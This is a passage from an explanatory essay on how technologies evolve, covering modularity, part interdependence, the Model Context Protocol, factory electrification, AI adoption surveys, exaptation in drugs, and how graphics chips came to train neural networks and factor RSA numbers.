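Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. In the circuit simulation, rewarding partly correct circuits gave the program similar clues. But the clicks help only because a correct dial stays correct while the burglar turns the others.

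Few real systems have parts as independent as the dials. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out in a few hours, but the differences between rooms take days to disappear. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures will change throughout the building. Similarly, the designer of one module in a nearly decomposable machine needs only a few summary facts about the others, such as their size and power draw.

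### Why it pays to test modules separately

Early computers were not modular. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School wrote that each new system "had to be designed from the ground up" (quoted in Harvard Gazette, *The impact of modularity on the computer industry*, 2000). Only new systems could use new technology, and keeping customers' older programs running became harder. In the 1960s IBM responded with the System/360, the first modular family of computers.

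A family like this depends on what Baldwin and Clark call design rules. According to the podcast The Innovation Show, Baldwin defines them as explicit constraints that let people who had no part in the original design build compatible pieces. Independent firms can then improve one module without asking the makers of the others.

*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) compares a module to a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the duty to make a trade. Engineers who test a new version of a module can adopt it if it is better and otherwise keep the old one. Suppose a computer has 100 parts, and redesigning a part makes it one point better or one point worse with equal probability. If the engineers have to accept or reject all 100 redesigns together, the good and bad results mostly cancel out, and the average gain is about 4 points. If they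 can judge each part separately, they keep the redesigns that worked, about half of them, and gain about 50 points.

In Clark and Baldwin's theory, a module's value depends on how much the results of redesigning it vary, what each experiment costs, and how much other modules depend on its design (its "visibility"). More variation is better because designers can discard the failures. The value of the whole system is the sum of the modules' values minus the cost of creating the modular architecture. In the example, an architecture that allowed separate tests would be worth creating at a cost of up to 46 points.

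Another drawback is that architects have to choose the design rules before they know which designs will turn out best. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, quote Baldwin and Clark's admission that the rules exclude "some parts of the design space". The 100-part example leaves out this drawback because it assumes that each part's value doesn't depend on the other parts.

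### How dependence between parts slows improvement

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a paper they published in a journal in 2011, modeled a technology whose parts do depend on each other. Each component has a cost, and changing one component affects the costs of d components, including itself. At each step, the model picks a component at random and draws new random costs for all d of them. It keeps the new costs only if their sum is lower than before. After many attempts t, the total cost C follows the rule

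C ∝ t^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The total number of components does not affect the exponent, so a technology with many parts can improve as fast as one with few if its parts are equally independent.

The rule is easiest to derive in the simplest case, where d and γ are both 1. If a component's cost is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, a random new cost is lower with probability c, and the average saving is then c/2. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c²/2, which shrinks quickly as the component gets cheaper, so the cost falls roughly as 1/t. When d is 3, the new costs of three components must all be low at the same time, which happens much less often. The table applies the formula with γ = 1.

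| Components affected by each change (d) | Cost after the number of attempts doubles | Increase in attempts needed to cut the cost to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 71% | 100 times |
| 3 | 79% | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 84% | 10,000 times |

Studies of manufacturing often find that costs fall to about 80 percent of their previous level each time cumulative production doubles, which is close to the figure in the third row. But this does not show that the typical d is 3, because independent components that are harder to improve (d = 1 and γ = 3) would give the same result.

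In most real designs, some components affect more of their neighbors than others. Engineers can make a component cheaper by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it, and how quickly it gets cheaper depends on the easiest of these routes. The bottleneck is the component that improves most slowly even by its easiest route. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design of seven components with one clear bottleneck, and its total cost fell in rare, large steps. The cost of a design with four equally slow components fell much more smoothly.

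Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested the prediction that technologies improve faster when their parts interfere less with each other. They studied 27 kinds of technology, whose performance had improved by between 3 and 65 percent a year. In each technology's 100 most-cited patents, they counted six words they took as signs of interference, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count accounts for roughly a third of the variation.

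This is weak support for the model. An inventor may write "overcome" about any difficulty, so the count could partly measure how hard a field is (γ) rather than d. Aircraft had the highest count, as one might expect, but CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest. Either their parts interfere with each other less than one would guess, or the words are a poor measure.

Designers cannot always reduce d. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. Signals in a chip carry so little power that designers can electrically isolate the components from each other. Machines that transfer power efficiently need closely matched components, and their side effects can be about as powerful as their intended effects. Weight limits also lead designers to give one part several jobs. Modularity has therefore probably helped computing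 more than it could help aviation.

### Patents with moderate interdependence

In McNerney and colleagues' model, dependence between parts can only do harm, because the parts' costs are added together and no part can make another more useful. In real technologies, parts can make each other more useful. The turbine in Whittle's jet engine was valuable because it drove the compressor, and the compressor made the turbine's job possible.

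Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson looked for both effects in American patents in their 2001 paper, *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System*. According to Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing, who reused their method, the subclasses that the patent office assigns to each patent stand in for its components. Fleming and Sorenson score how easily a subclass recombines by dividing the number of different subclasses it has appeared with by the number of earlier patents it appeared in. A subclass that appeared in 20 patents with 40 different partners scores 2, and one that appeared in 20 patents with 5 partners scores 0.25. A patent's interdependence is the inverse of the average score of its subclasses.

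Fleming and Sorenson found that inventions with moderately interdependent parts did best, measured by how often later patents cited them. When parts depend heavily on each other, changing one upsets many others, and inventors spend their effort on the side effects. Parts that hardly interact are easy to combine, but inventors have less chance of finding a combination much better than the sum of its parts. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing attribute this partly to design rules, which make parts independent by ruling out some designs. They cite a 2004 study by Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal that likewise found poor results at both extremes.

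The patent measure is indirect. Two subclasses may rarely appear together because their components are hard to combine, or because nobody has wanted or thought to combine them. The result does not contradict McNerney and colleagues, who modeled how fast people can make an existing design cheaper, while Fleming and Sorenson measured how useful new inventions turned out to be. A company could reasonably want very independent parts for cutting the cost of an existing design and somewhat less independent ones for inventing something new.

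### Shared parts and connections in AI software

Software has no weight and carries no mechanical power, so programmers are freer than aircraft designers to choose where one module ends and the next begins. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, describe a common argument that modular designs make later changes easier, even changes nobody foresaw at the start.

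AI researchers rely on several layers of modules. A framework such as PyTorch supplies ready-made pieces of neural networks and automatically works out how to adjust the network's weights during training, so researchers can try a new arrangement without redoing the calculus by hand. The framework in turn uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming layer for running general calculations on its GPUs, so most researchers never have to write GPU code themselves.

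These layers also have drawbacks. Programs written directly for CUDA do not run unchanged on other companies' chips, so a rival chipmaker has to offer more than a good chip. Frameworks can also hide useful interactions between operations. If a framework runs two operations separately, the GPU may write the first result to memory and then read it back for the second. Programmers can often save time by fusing the two into one operation, but they have to look inside modules that the framework was meant to let them ignore.

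Trained networks can be components too. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Other people can then build the model into a product or train it further for a special purpose, without paying for the original training. They can swap the whole model for another, but its internals are much less modular. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so nobody can replace only its knowledge of French, for example.

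A recent example of a standard interface is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect models to outside tools and data. AlgeriaTech's *From Experimental Spec to Infrastructure Layer* explains that a developer builds the connection to a tool once, and any compatible AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using tools) can then call it. Linking 5 models to 100 tools through a shared protocol takes 105 connectors, one for each model and each tool, instead of the 500 needed to link every pair separately.

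In December 2025, the MCP Protocol Blog counted 10,000 active servers, which are programs that make tools available through MCP. It also counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of the kits for building them. Anthropic's competitors had added MCP support to ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads at over 400 million by July 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of developers because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but there are also signs of real use. Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, reports in the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that agents now make nearly 20 percent of its monthly interactive queries.

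The same announcement shows how an early design choice can cause problems later. MCP originally kept a session open between an application and a server, which made it harder to spread requests across many machines. The database company Supabase ran its server without sessions, so its tools could not easily stop and ask users to confirm that they wanted to delete data. The July 2026 version removed sessions and let tools ask such questions without a permanently open connection.

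Many developers had asked for the change, but those whose software relied on session identifiers now have to rewrite part of it. The maintainers promise to keep outdated features working for at least twelve months, and the Model Context Protocol team plans to start work on each regular release eight months ahead. A company that controls both sides of a connection can change them together whenever it likes, but even a popular improvement takes much longer once thousands of other developers depend on the interface.

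## How the economy reorganizes around new technology families and creates new needs

An economy takes much longer to adjust to a new domain, or family of related technologies, than developers take to adjust to a new interface. The domain of electronics, for example, includes transistors and capacitors, as well as the methods engineers use to design circuits and the instruments they use to test them.

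Engineers leave much of what they know about a domain unwritten. Arthur calls this knowledge deep craft, and it includes knowing what other people have already tried and whom to ask when something goes wrong. It tends to stay in one place, and it can outlast the industry that built it. Arthur told strategy+business that after the tire companies left Akron, Ohio, in the 1980s, people there still understood polymers so well that they developed many other things with them.

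A domain's development may also depend on advances elsewhere. *more on nature of technology* (2010), a blog post about Arthur's book, gives the example of surgery. Operations were rare until doctors had anesthetics to stop the pain, antiseptics to prevent infection, and enough knowledge of the body to tell which operations would help.

### Doing an old job with parts from another domain

Arthur uses the term "redomaining" for doing an old job with components from a different domain. Redomaining is attractive because every domain has limits that no improvement within it can remove. An essay on HackerNoon illustrates this with the move from canals to railways in the 1830s. Trains avoid the water resistance that even a better barge faces. Line printers were similarly limited because they were, as Arthur describes them, essentially typewriters run by a computer. Unlike laser printers, they could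 not print images or change the size of the type.

Aircraft controls show what redomaining involves. In an older airplane, cables and rods connect the pilot's stick to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire airplane, sensors turn the movement of the stick into electrical signals, a computer calculates how far each surface should move, and powered actuators move it. The pilot's job is much the same, but the computer can override a command that would stall the airplane. It can also make many small corrections every second, which lets designers build fighters too unstable for a human to fly unaided. The new system creates new needs, such as backup computers and ways to test the software.

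By the 1970s, microprocessors had made such controls feasible for airliners, but Airbus also had commercial and political reasons to use them. It was a young European company competing with American manufacturers, and many Europeans then feared falling behind the United States in technology.

Many airplanes still use cables to move their control surfaces. AVweb's *Fly-by-Wire Fantasies* points out that the B-52H bomber carries the latest electronics but still has the control system it was built with half a century earlier. If the old system works well and a new one would do no better, owners have little reason to pay for the change.

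Banking went through a different kind of redomaining, because most of what changed was procedure. Bank clerks already kept accounts and made transfers on paper. Around 1970, as Arthur recounted on The Jim Rutt Show, banks realized that mainframe computers could store the accounts and do the arithmetic. He stresses that a bank adopts only the parts of computing it can use and combines them with what it already does.

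Industries often start with the easiest combination. Film studios first used computers for bookkeeping, which did not change how they made films. They began making special effects digitally only in the 1980s, and this led to new kinds of films.

### From the locomotive to a railway economy

Arthur describes economic change in six steps, which he illustrates with the steam locomotive. Around 1829, engineers built the locomotive from existing parts, including the steam engine, the boiler, cranks and iron wheels. It replaced the horses that had pulled trains. It also created a need for iron rails and for organizations that could run a railway. Canals and horse haulage declined, and so did the demand for whatever had served them. The locomotive became a component of larger systems for moving goods. Finally, costs and prices changed across the economy, which gave people new reasons to invent.

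These steps can overlap, and any of them can set off others. But Arthur doesn't say how long they take, so we can't use his scheme to predict how fast an economy will change.

Some of the changes are social. Steam engines and textile machinery made large mills possible, and abuses in those mills led to child safety laws, rules on working conditions and modern labor unions. *more on nature of technology* suggests that the telegraph changed communication much faster than the railroad changed transport, and speculates that more extensive revolutions take longer. That is plausible, since a telegraph line takes far less work to build than a railway, and people can benefit from it without moving their homes or factories.

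### Why electric motors took decades to change factories

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of such a delay in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. As History News Network summarizes it, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

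*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains what had to change in a typical steam-powered factory. One engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or factory.

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For years, most of them replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One such motor drove 1,200 looms in a Connecticut textile mill. Steam was usually still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power. *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth, 1993) concludes that where steam was already established, electric drive had a chance only if it could do something steam could not easily do.

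In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could switch off idle groups, and they typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a 25 percent saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

The bigger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, move one without disturbing the others, and use the space under the ceiling for cranes. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a Columbia University professor, summarized manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, so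 he was not neutral, but even a much smaller gain would have been worth more than the coal saved.

Manufacturers still had good reasons to delay switching to separate motors. Separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a single motor driving the whole group, because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Owners also had working shafts and belts, often in multistory buildings designed around a steam engine, and much of the benefit of separate motors required a new layout. One shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its shafts in 1962.

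The table combines Devine's figures for motors with his figures for productivity in American manufacturing, rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | largest source by 1920 | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 220 | 107 |

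Output per hour rose by 28 percent from 1899 to 1919 and by 72 percent from 1919 to 1929. Electricity had already overtaken steam by 1920, so the number of motors alone does not explain the timing. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the surge to a new way of running factories, based on electric power, that saved capital as well as labor. This fits the last column, where output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then recovered. However, American manufacturing also changed in other ways in the 1920s, including the spread of the assembly line, and the causes cannot be separated using these figures.

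### AI use and company profits

AI seems to be at a similar stage in many companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Among those who used AI in their own work, 80 percent said it made them more productive. But only 37 percent of all respondents said AI had contributed at all to their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

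The figure of nine in ten makes AI look more widespread than it is. By the same standard, a factory with a single motor would have counted as electrified. Only 44 percent of respondents said their organization was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38 percent in 2025. The sample also leans toward big companies, since more than a third of respondents worked for organizations with revenues of at least $1 billion. Among smaller organizations, only a third were scaling AI across the enterprise.

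AI is also replacing activities more slowly than managers expected. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their organization's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. AI is having a clearer effect on software purchases. About a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools.

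Tinkoff and colleagues think companies gain more when they redesign their work around AI than when they add AI to existing routines. They call a respondent's organization a high performer if at least 5 percent of its operating profit comes from AI and the respondent describes the value it gets from AI as significant. About 6 percent of respondents were from high performers. Nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others.

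This resembles the lesson of the factories, but the evidence is weaker. Only 92 respondents counted as high performers, and companies that were already profiting from AI may have been more willing to reorganize. Among respondents who reported a fundamental redesign, about 16 percent were high performers, compared with roughly 2 percent of those who reported none, so most of those who redesigned their work had not achieved results on that scale.

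A technology that never paid off could look the same in its early years as electricity did, so the comparison does not show that large profits from AI are on the way. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of David's argument, stresses that such transitions depend on particular circumstances and on the path already taken. AI may also spread faster than electric motors did. A company can use a model over the internet without rebuilding anything, and a large language model can help write the software that connects it to the company's records. But even with better software, managers still have to decide who checks the model's work and who is responsible for its mistakes.

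### Where new needs come from

Rails, backup computers and workflow redesign all met needs that hardly existed before the technologies they served. Arthur uses the term "opportunity niche" for a need that a new technology could meet, and he gives three sources of such niches. The first is human wants, such as food, health and entertainment, which grow more elaborate as people get richer. The second is existing technologies, which need other technologies to make, supply and maintain them. The third is the problems that technologies cause. For example, British mines flooded as miners dug deeper, and Newcomen's steam engine met the resulting need for better pumps.

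A technology can appear before people see much practical use for it. W. Brian Arthur says that people saw few uses for the laser when it appeared around 1960. He also writes, in a book passage quoted on his Goodreads page, that without unmet needs "nothing novel would appear in technology." This is too strong if a need means a practical use that somebody had in mind. If the physicists' curiosity also counts as a need, then almost any invention meets one.

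Arthur also holds that most demand for new technologies now comes from technology itself. His example is the car, which required oil exploration, drilling, refining, mass production, gasoline stations and repair shops. The list is convincing, but whether such needs make up most of demand depends on how one classifies purchases. A refinery buys valves to make gasoline, which drivers buy to get somewhere. The demand for valves comes from technology if one looks only at the immediate buyer, but from a human want if one traces the purchase to its final use. Economists call the refinery's demand for valves derived demand, because it would vanish if nobody wanted the final product.

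Still, existing technology largely determines which specific things are needed, such as particular valves, while people's wants and their ability to pay largely determine how much they buy. People wanted to travel long before anyone needed to refine gasoline, and they could have traveled in electric cars instead. The HackerNoon essay objects that Arthur's picture of engineers responding to prices leaves out whose needs those prices reflect. Treatment for a disease that afflicts only poor people has a small market, however badly they need it.

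### Whether demand or science leads invention

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether inventions come mainly from what buyers want or from what scientists discover. Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He compared American patents on capital goods, such as railroad equipment, with investment by the industries that used them. Patents on an industry's equipment tended to rise after its investment rose, and industries that invested more attracted more inventions. Schmookler concluded that inventors work on what they expect to sell. He thought science played a part, but that inventors usually knew enough to meet a strong demand in one way or another.

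Schmookler's evidence supports part of Arthur's claim, because it shows that industries draw inventors toward the equipment those industries already use. It cannot show that most demand comes from technology, because Schmookler concentrated on capital goods, which businesses buy to produce something else, and so did not set out to compare businesses' needs with consumers' needs.

The economist Nathan Rosenberg objected that demand does not explain well why an invention appears when it does. People have always wanted cures for infections, but doctors made little progress until they understood bacteria. In *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979), David Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed studies that seemed to show that demand drives innovation. They found that many of these studies counted any need an innovation met as evidence of demand, a test that almost any successful product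 would pass. Economists define demand as how much people will buy at each price, so if sales rise only because a discovery made a product cheaper, demand has not changed.

Rosenberg's own work on bottlenecks offers a better way to connect needs with inventions. He argued in 1969 that when engineers improve one part of a system, another part often starts to hold the system back, and inventors then turn their attention there. For example, high-speed steel, introduced around 1900, could cut metal much faster than older steels, but existing machine tools were not strong enough to run at those speeds, so manufacturers had to redesign them. This pattern fits Arthur's account of how one technology creates needs for others. A bottleneck gives inventors a more definite target than a general wish for cheaper metal parts, though they may still not find a solution.

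Science and demand mattered at different stages in the development of the lithium-ion battery. According to an AEI essay based on a history by Brian Potter, Ford researchers showed in the 1960s that ions could move quickly through certain materials. Stanford researchers studied why, and found that ions could also slip in and out of the layers of a solid. Exxon and many other laboratories tried to use these effects to make a safe, durable battery, and Sony brought one to market in 1991. Makers of phones, laptops and later electric cars then bought batteries in growing numbers, and the cost fell by an estimated 18 to 20 percent each time production doubled.

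Demand for electric cars could not have produced this battery in 1960, because nobody yet knew the effects that make it work. But without large markets, manufacturers would have had much less reason to keep making it cheaper. Rosenberg's objection applies best to the early years, and Schmookler's argument to the later ones, when engineers had a working product and many ways to improve it.

### What AI needs, and who decides how much

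AI needs chips and electricity because its calculations run on processors, which use power. Engineers can reduce the power needed for each calculation, but not to zero.

The total amount of computing needed depends on what people decide to build and use. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) reports that the five largest cloud companies are on course for more than $650 billion of capital spending in 2026. It adds that spending on this scale makes sense only if their business customers eventually get the productivity gains that have so far been hard to find. Much of the present demand for chips and power therefore depends on the expectation of those gains. If investors lost confidence, companies would order fewer chips, even though each calculation would need as much computing as before.

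Better efficiency does not necessarily shrink the total either. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the McKinsey report, notes that the price of a token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, has fallen, but the number of tokens people use has grown even faster. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. In Rosenberg's terms, cost has become a bottleneck for these organizations, which gives engineers a reason to work on cheaper chips and more efficient models. Governments and utilities also affect the outcome, because they decide where companies may build power plants and how soon a new data center can connect to the grid.

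Safety testing depends even more on people's decisions. A developer has to test whether a model can do its job, or customers will not keep paying for it. But a model will still work if nobody has checked whether it would help a criminal or take actions its user never authorized. The possible harm creates a need for such tests in Arthur's sense of a problem that a technology causes. That need becomes paid demand only when a law requires the tests, a customer insists on them, or the developer decides that an accident would cost more than the tests.

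Some customers have begun to act on these risks. In the McKinsey survey, high performers were much more likely than other respondents to say their organization was working to prevent unauthorized or unintended actions by AI. But customers have most reason to guard against harm to themselves. If a model mainly endangers people who neither make it nor buy it, the market gives developers little reason to test for that danger, and governments may have to require testing. The textile mills had the same problem. Their machines ran just as well with children tending them, and workers and reformers had to press for the laws that protected those children.

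## Parts used for purposes they were not made for, and the case of the graphics processor

Engineers can often meet a new need with a part made for a different job, and sometimes they have the part before anyone has thought of the need. In 1945 a magnetron, a radar component that produces microwaves, melted a candy bar in the pocket of Spencer, an engineer at Raytheon. Raytheon modified the magnetron for cooking and introduced the first microwave oven in 1947 (Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, 2017).

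The word for this, exaptation, comes from biology. Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed it in *Exaptation* for features that evolved for some other use, or for no use at all, and later took on their present role. They kept "adaptation" for features that natural selection shaped for their current role. Their best-known example is feathers, which, according to a common hypothesis, may first have kept small dinosaurs warm, then helped them catch insects, and later helped them fly. In this account, natural selection reshaped the feathers after each change of use, so exaptation and adaptation alternated.

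Not all biologists think they need the word "exaptation". *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) argues that a change of function, such as the modification of a penguin's wings into flippers, does not need a new term. The objection is weaker for technology, because patents, advertisements and drug approvals usually record what the makers intended.

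Nicholas Dew, Saras Sarasvathy and Sankaran Venkataraman brought exaptation into economics in 2004. They argued that it links the development of technology to the creation of new markets and exposes businesses to a kind of uncertainty whose probabilities they cannot estimate. In their 2016 introduction to a set of papers on exaptation, Pierpaolo Andriani and Gino Cattani treated it as a source of innovation in its own right. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, a study of how people modify IKEA products, contrasts exaptation with changes that leave a product's intended function much the same. One of its examples is Nintendo's Wii controller, which used the kind of accelerometer that detects sudden motion for car airbags.

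Real cases can be less clear. Andriani and his co-authors count the first amplifier as an exaptation of the triode, although amplification was one of the uses de Forest, its inventor, had early hopes for.

### How often drugs acquire new uses

To measure exaptation, Andriani and colleagues counted a new use only if they found a new or changed market. A shop that sold cake pans as flying discs would qualify, even if nobody had altered the pans. Children throwing the pans at each other would not, because they may be doing no more than they would with snowballs. A designer who only imagines the pan as a flying toy would not qualify either, because nothing has changed.

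They chose drugs because regulators record what a drug is for when it enters the market, while doctors can later prescribe it for other conditions. Their sample was 83 drugs with new active molecules that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1998 and 2000. In a commercial database, they found 430 further uses that had emerged by 2013.

The researchers placed each drug's original and later uses on a standard classification of diseases, which branches from 17 general classes into narrower ones. If a later use fell into a different class or subclass, they treated it as a possible exaptation. They ruled out 26 uses because someone had published on them before the drug reached the market. Two people then examined how the drug worked and what the disease was for every use, and rejected 62 uses that the classification alone had marked as exaptations. The classification can make a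 drug for cancer pain, for example, look like a cancer drug.

The final count was 179 exaptations, about 42 percent of the later uses. More than half of the drugs, 46 of the 83, had none, while one had 45.

The most extreme case was thalidomide, which came out in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and caused severe birth defects. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a patient with an agonizing complication of leprosy, hoping to sedate him, and the complication itself disappeared. Doctors later found that the drug worked against several conditions associated with AIDS and against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

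About 95 percent of the uses that the researchers classed as radical, such as the first good treatment for a disease, were exaptations. But there were only about 20 radical uses, and seven were uses of thalidomide.

The 42 percent would also include uses found by deliberately testing a drug against an unrelated disease, as well as those a doctor found by accident, so it doesn't measure luck. Other industries may well have a lower share, because a drug travels through the whole body and can affect many processes there, while a hinge has fewer chances to have other effects.

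### How a chip for games came to train neural networks

A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels that refreshes 60 times a second needs about 124 million pixel colors every second. A graphics processor computes most of them by applying the same few instructions to different data, and it can usually compute one pixel without waiting for the result of another. Similarly, to move an object in a scene, it multiplies the coordinates of every corner point by the same 4-by-4 table of numbers, or matrix. An ordinary processor uses much of its area to run one varied sequence of instructions quickly. Designers of graphics processors used that space for many simple arithmetic units instead.

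A layer of a neural network needs the same kind of arithmetic. If its inputs are x₁ to xₙ, output number i is

yᵢ = f(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ),

where the w's and b are adjustable numbers and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications, and the chip can work on all the outputs at once. Mathematically, this is the matrix multiplication that turns a spaceship on the screen, with a much bigger matrix.

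Early graphics chips could not easily run a neural network, because they offered game developers a fixed set of effects. In 2001 Nvidia's GeForce 3 let developers write shaders, short programs that control how the chip processes each point or pixel. Developers wanted shaders for more convincing water, skin and shadows. By 2003 shaders could also handle numbers with a decimal point, which scientists needed much more than gamers did.

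Scientists soon began to use shaders for their own calculations, but they had to set up the work as a drawing task. They stored their data as an image, wrote the calculation as a shader, had the chip draw a rectangle, and read the answer from the colors. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung did this in 2004 with a neural network that found text in pictures, and it ran about 20 times as fast as on an ordinary processor.

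Ian Buck, a graduate student at Stanford, developed a language called Brook that let programmers use graphics chips without dealing with graphics. He then joined Nvidia and worked on CUDA, which the company announced in 2006. Nvidia also changed the chips themselves, for example by letting calculations share data while they ran, and it put the new features in ordinary gaming cards. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in a 2023 speech that the added cost hurt profits for many years. He recalled hoping for uses such as scientific computing, physics simulations and image processing.

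In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported that such a card could train large deep belief networks, a type of neural network, up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor. They kept the network's weights in the card's own memory because moving data on and off the card is slow. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. For sparse coding, a different learning method, the card was 5 to 15 times as fast as the processor.

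Comparisons like this depend on how well the program for the ordinary processor is written. In 2010 researchers at Intel, which sold ordinary processors, tuned 14 common calculations for both kinds of chip and found that the graphics card was only about 2.5 times as fast on average. Even so, a university laboratory could buy the card in a shop. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that brought much of the field over to GPUs in 2012, was trained on two gaming cards.

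As with feathers, a redesign followed the new use, and chip designers began to make chips specifically for neural networks. Google started using its Tensor Processing Unit in 2015. The chip has 65,536 small multipliers in a grid and works with low-precision numbers, which are good enough for running many trained networks. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one operation. Nvidia's main chips for AI data centers no longer have a display connector.

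It was lucky that games and neural networks needed such similar arithmetic, and that millions of gamers had already paid for the chips. Companies had earlier tried making chips specifically for neural networks. Intel brought one out in 1989, but demand was too low to fund decades of improvement. Most of what happened after 2001 was deliberate. Buck and Nvidia set out to make graphics chips useful for general calculation, and Nvidia kept spending on the idea before it had many customers, though the company didn't know that neural networks would be the most valuable use.

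### Factoring large numbers on chips bought for AI

In September 2026, the GPU's success in AI helped with a much older problem. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers when one knows only their product. RSA Laboratories once published a series of such products as a challenge. The fastest method publicly known for large numbers, the number field sieve, tries to find two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. To factor 91, for example, one can notice that

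10² − 3² = 91, so 91 = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13.

To factor a number with hundreds of digits, computers first collect billions of clues, a step called sieving, and then solve an enormous system of equations to combine the clues into squares. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the previous record used the open-source program CADO-NFS and took roughly 2,700 years of processor time across tens of thousands of machines.

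Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition started from the same program. As kjfriedo explains in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu moved the demanding steps to GPUs, and Cognition's Devin agents helped write and speed up the code, tune the settings and organize the runs. He estimates that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. Lu described the agents' work in a technical post six days after obtaining the factors. Scientific American had earlier reported that he seemingly used no AI.

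*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of a larger number. Weis found them with Anthropic's Claude on September 19. He too adapted existing software for GPUs, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The GPUs were otherwise idle, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The figures below come from *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks the records.

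| Number | Size | Date | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

The 2048-bit keys in common use remain far out of reach. *Is RSA broken?* puts them at about 35 billion times harder than RSA-896.

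The method and the idea of using GPUs both already existed. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes running one step of the number field sieve on a GTX 580, the same model of gaming card that trained AlexNet, when the factoring record was still 768 bits. The sieving itself stayed on ordinary processors because it needed so much memory. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs a related method entirely on GPUs and has factored numbers of up to 155 digits. The agents therefore helped most with the engineering. Adapting a complicated program to a different chip takes a lot of skilled work, which can keep people from trying a reuse they already know about.

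Whether factoring numbers on tensor cores counts as exaptation is debatable. Nobody designed tensor cores for number theory, but Nvidia has sold its chips for general calculation, which includes factoring, since it introduced CUDA. Unintended uses are harder to find for components with more general purposes.

### The hardware lottery

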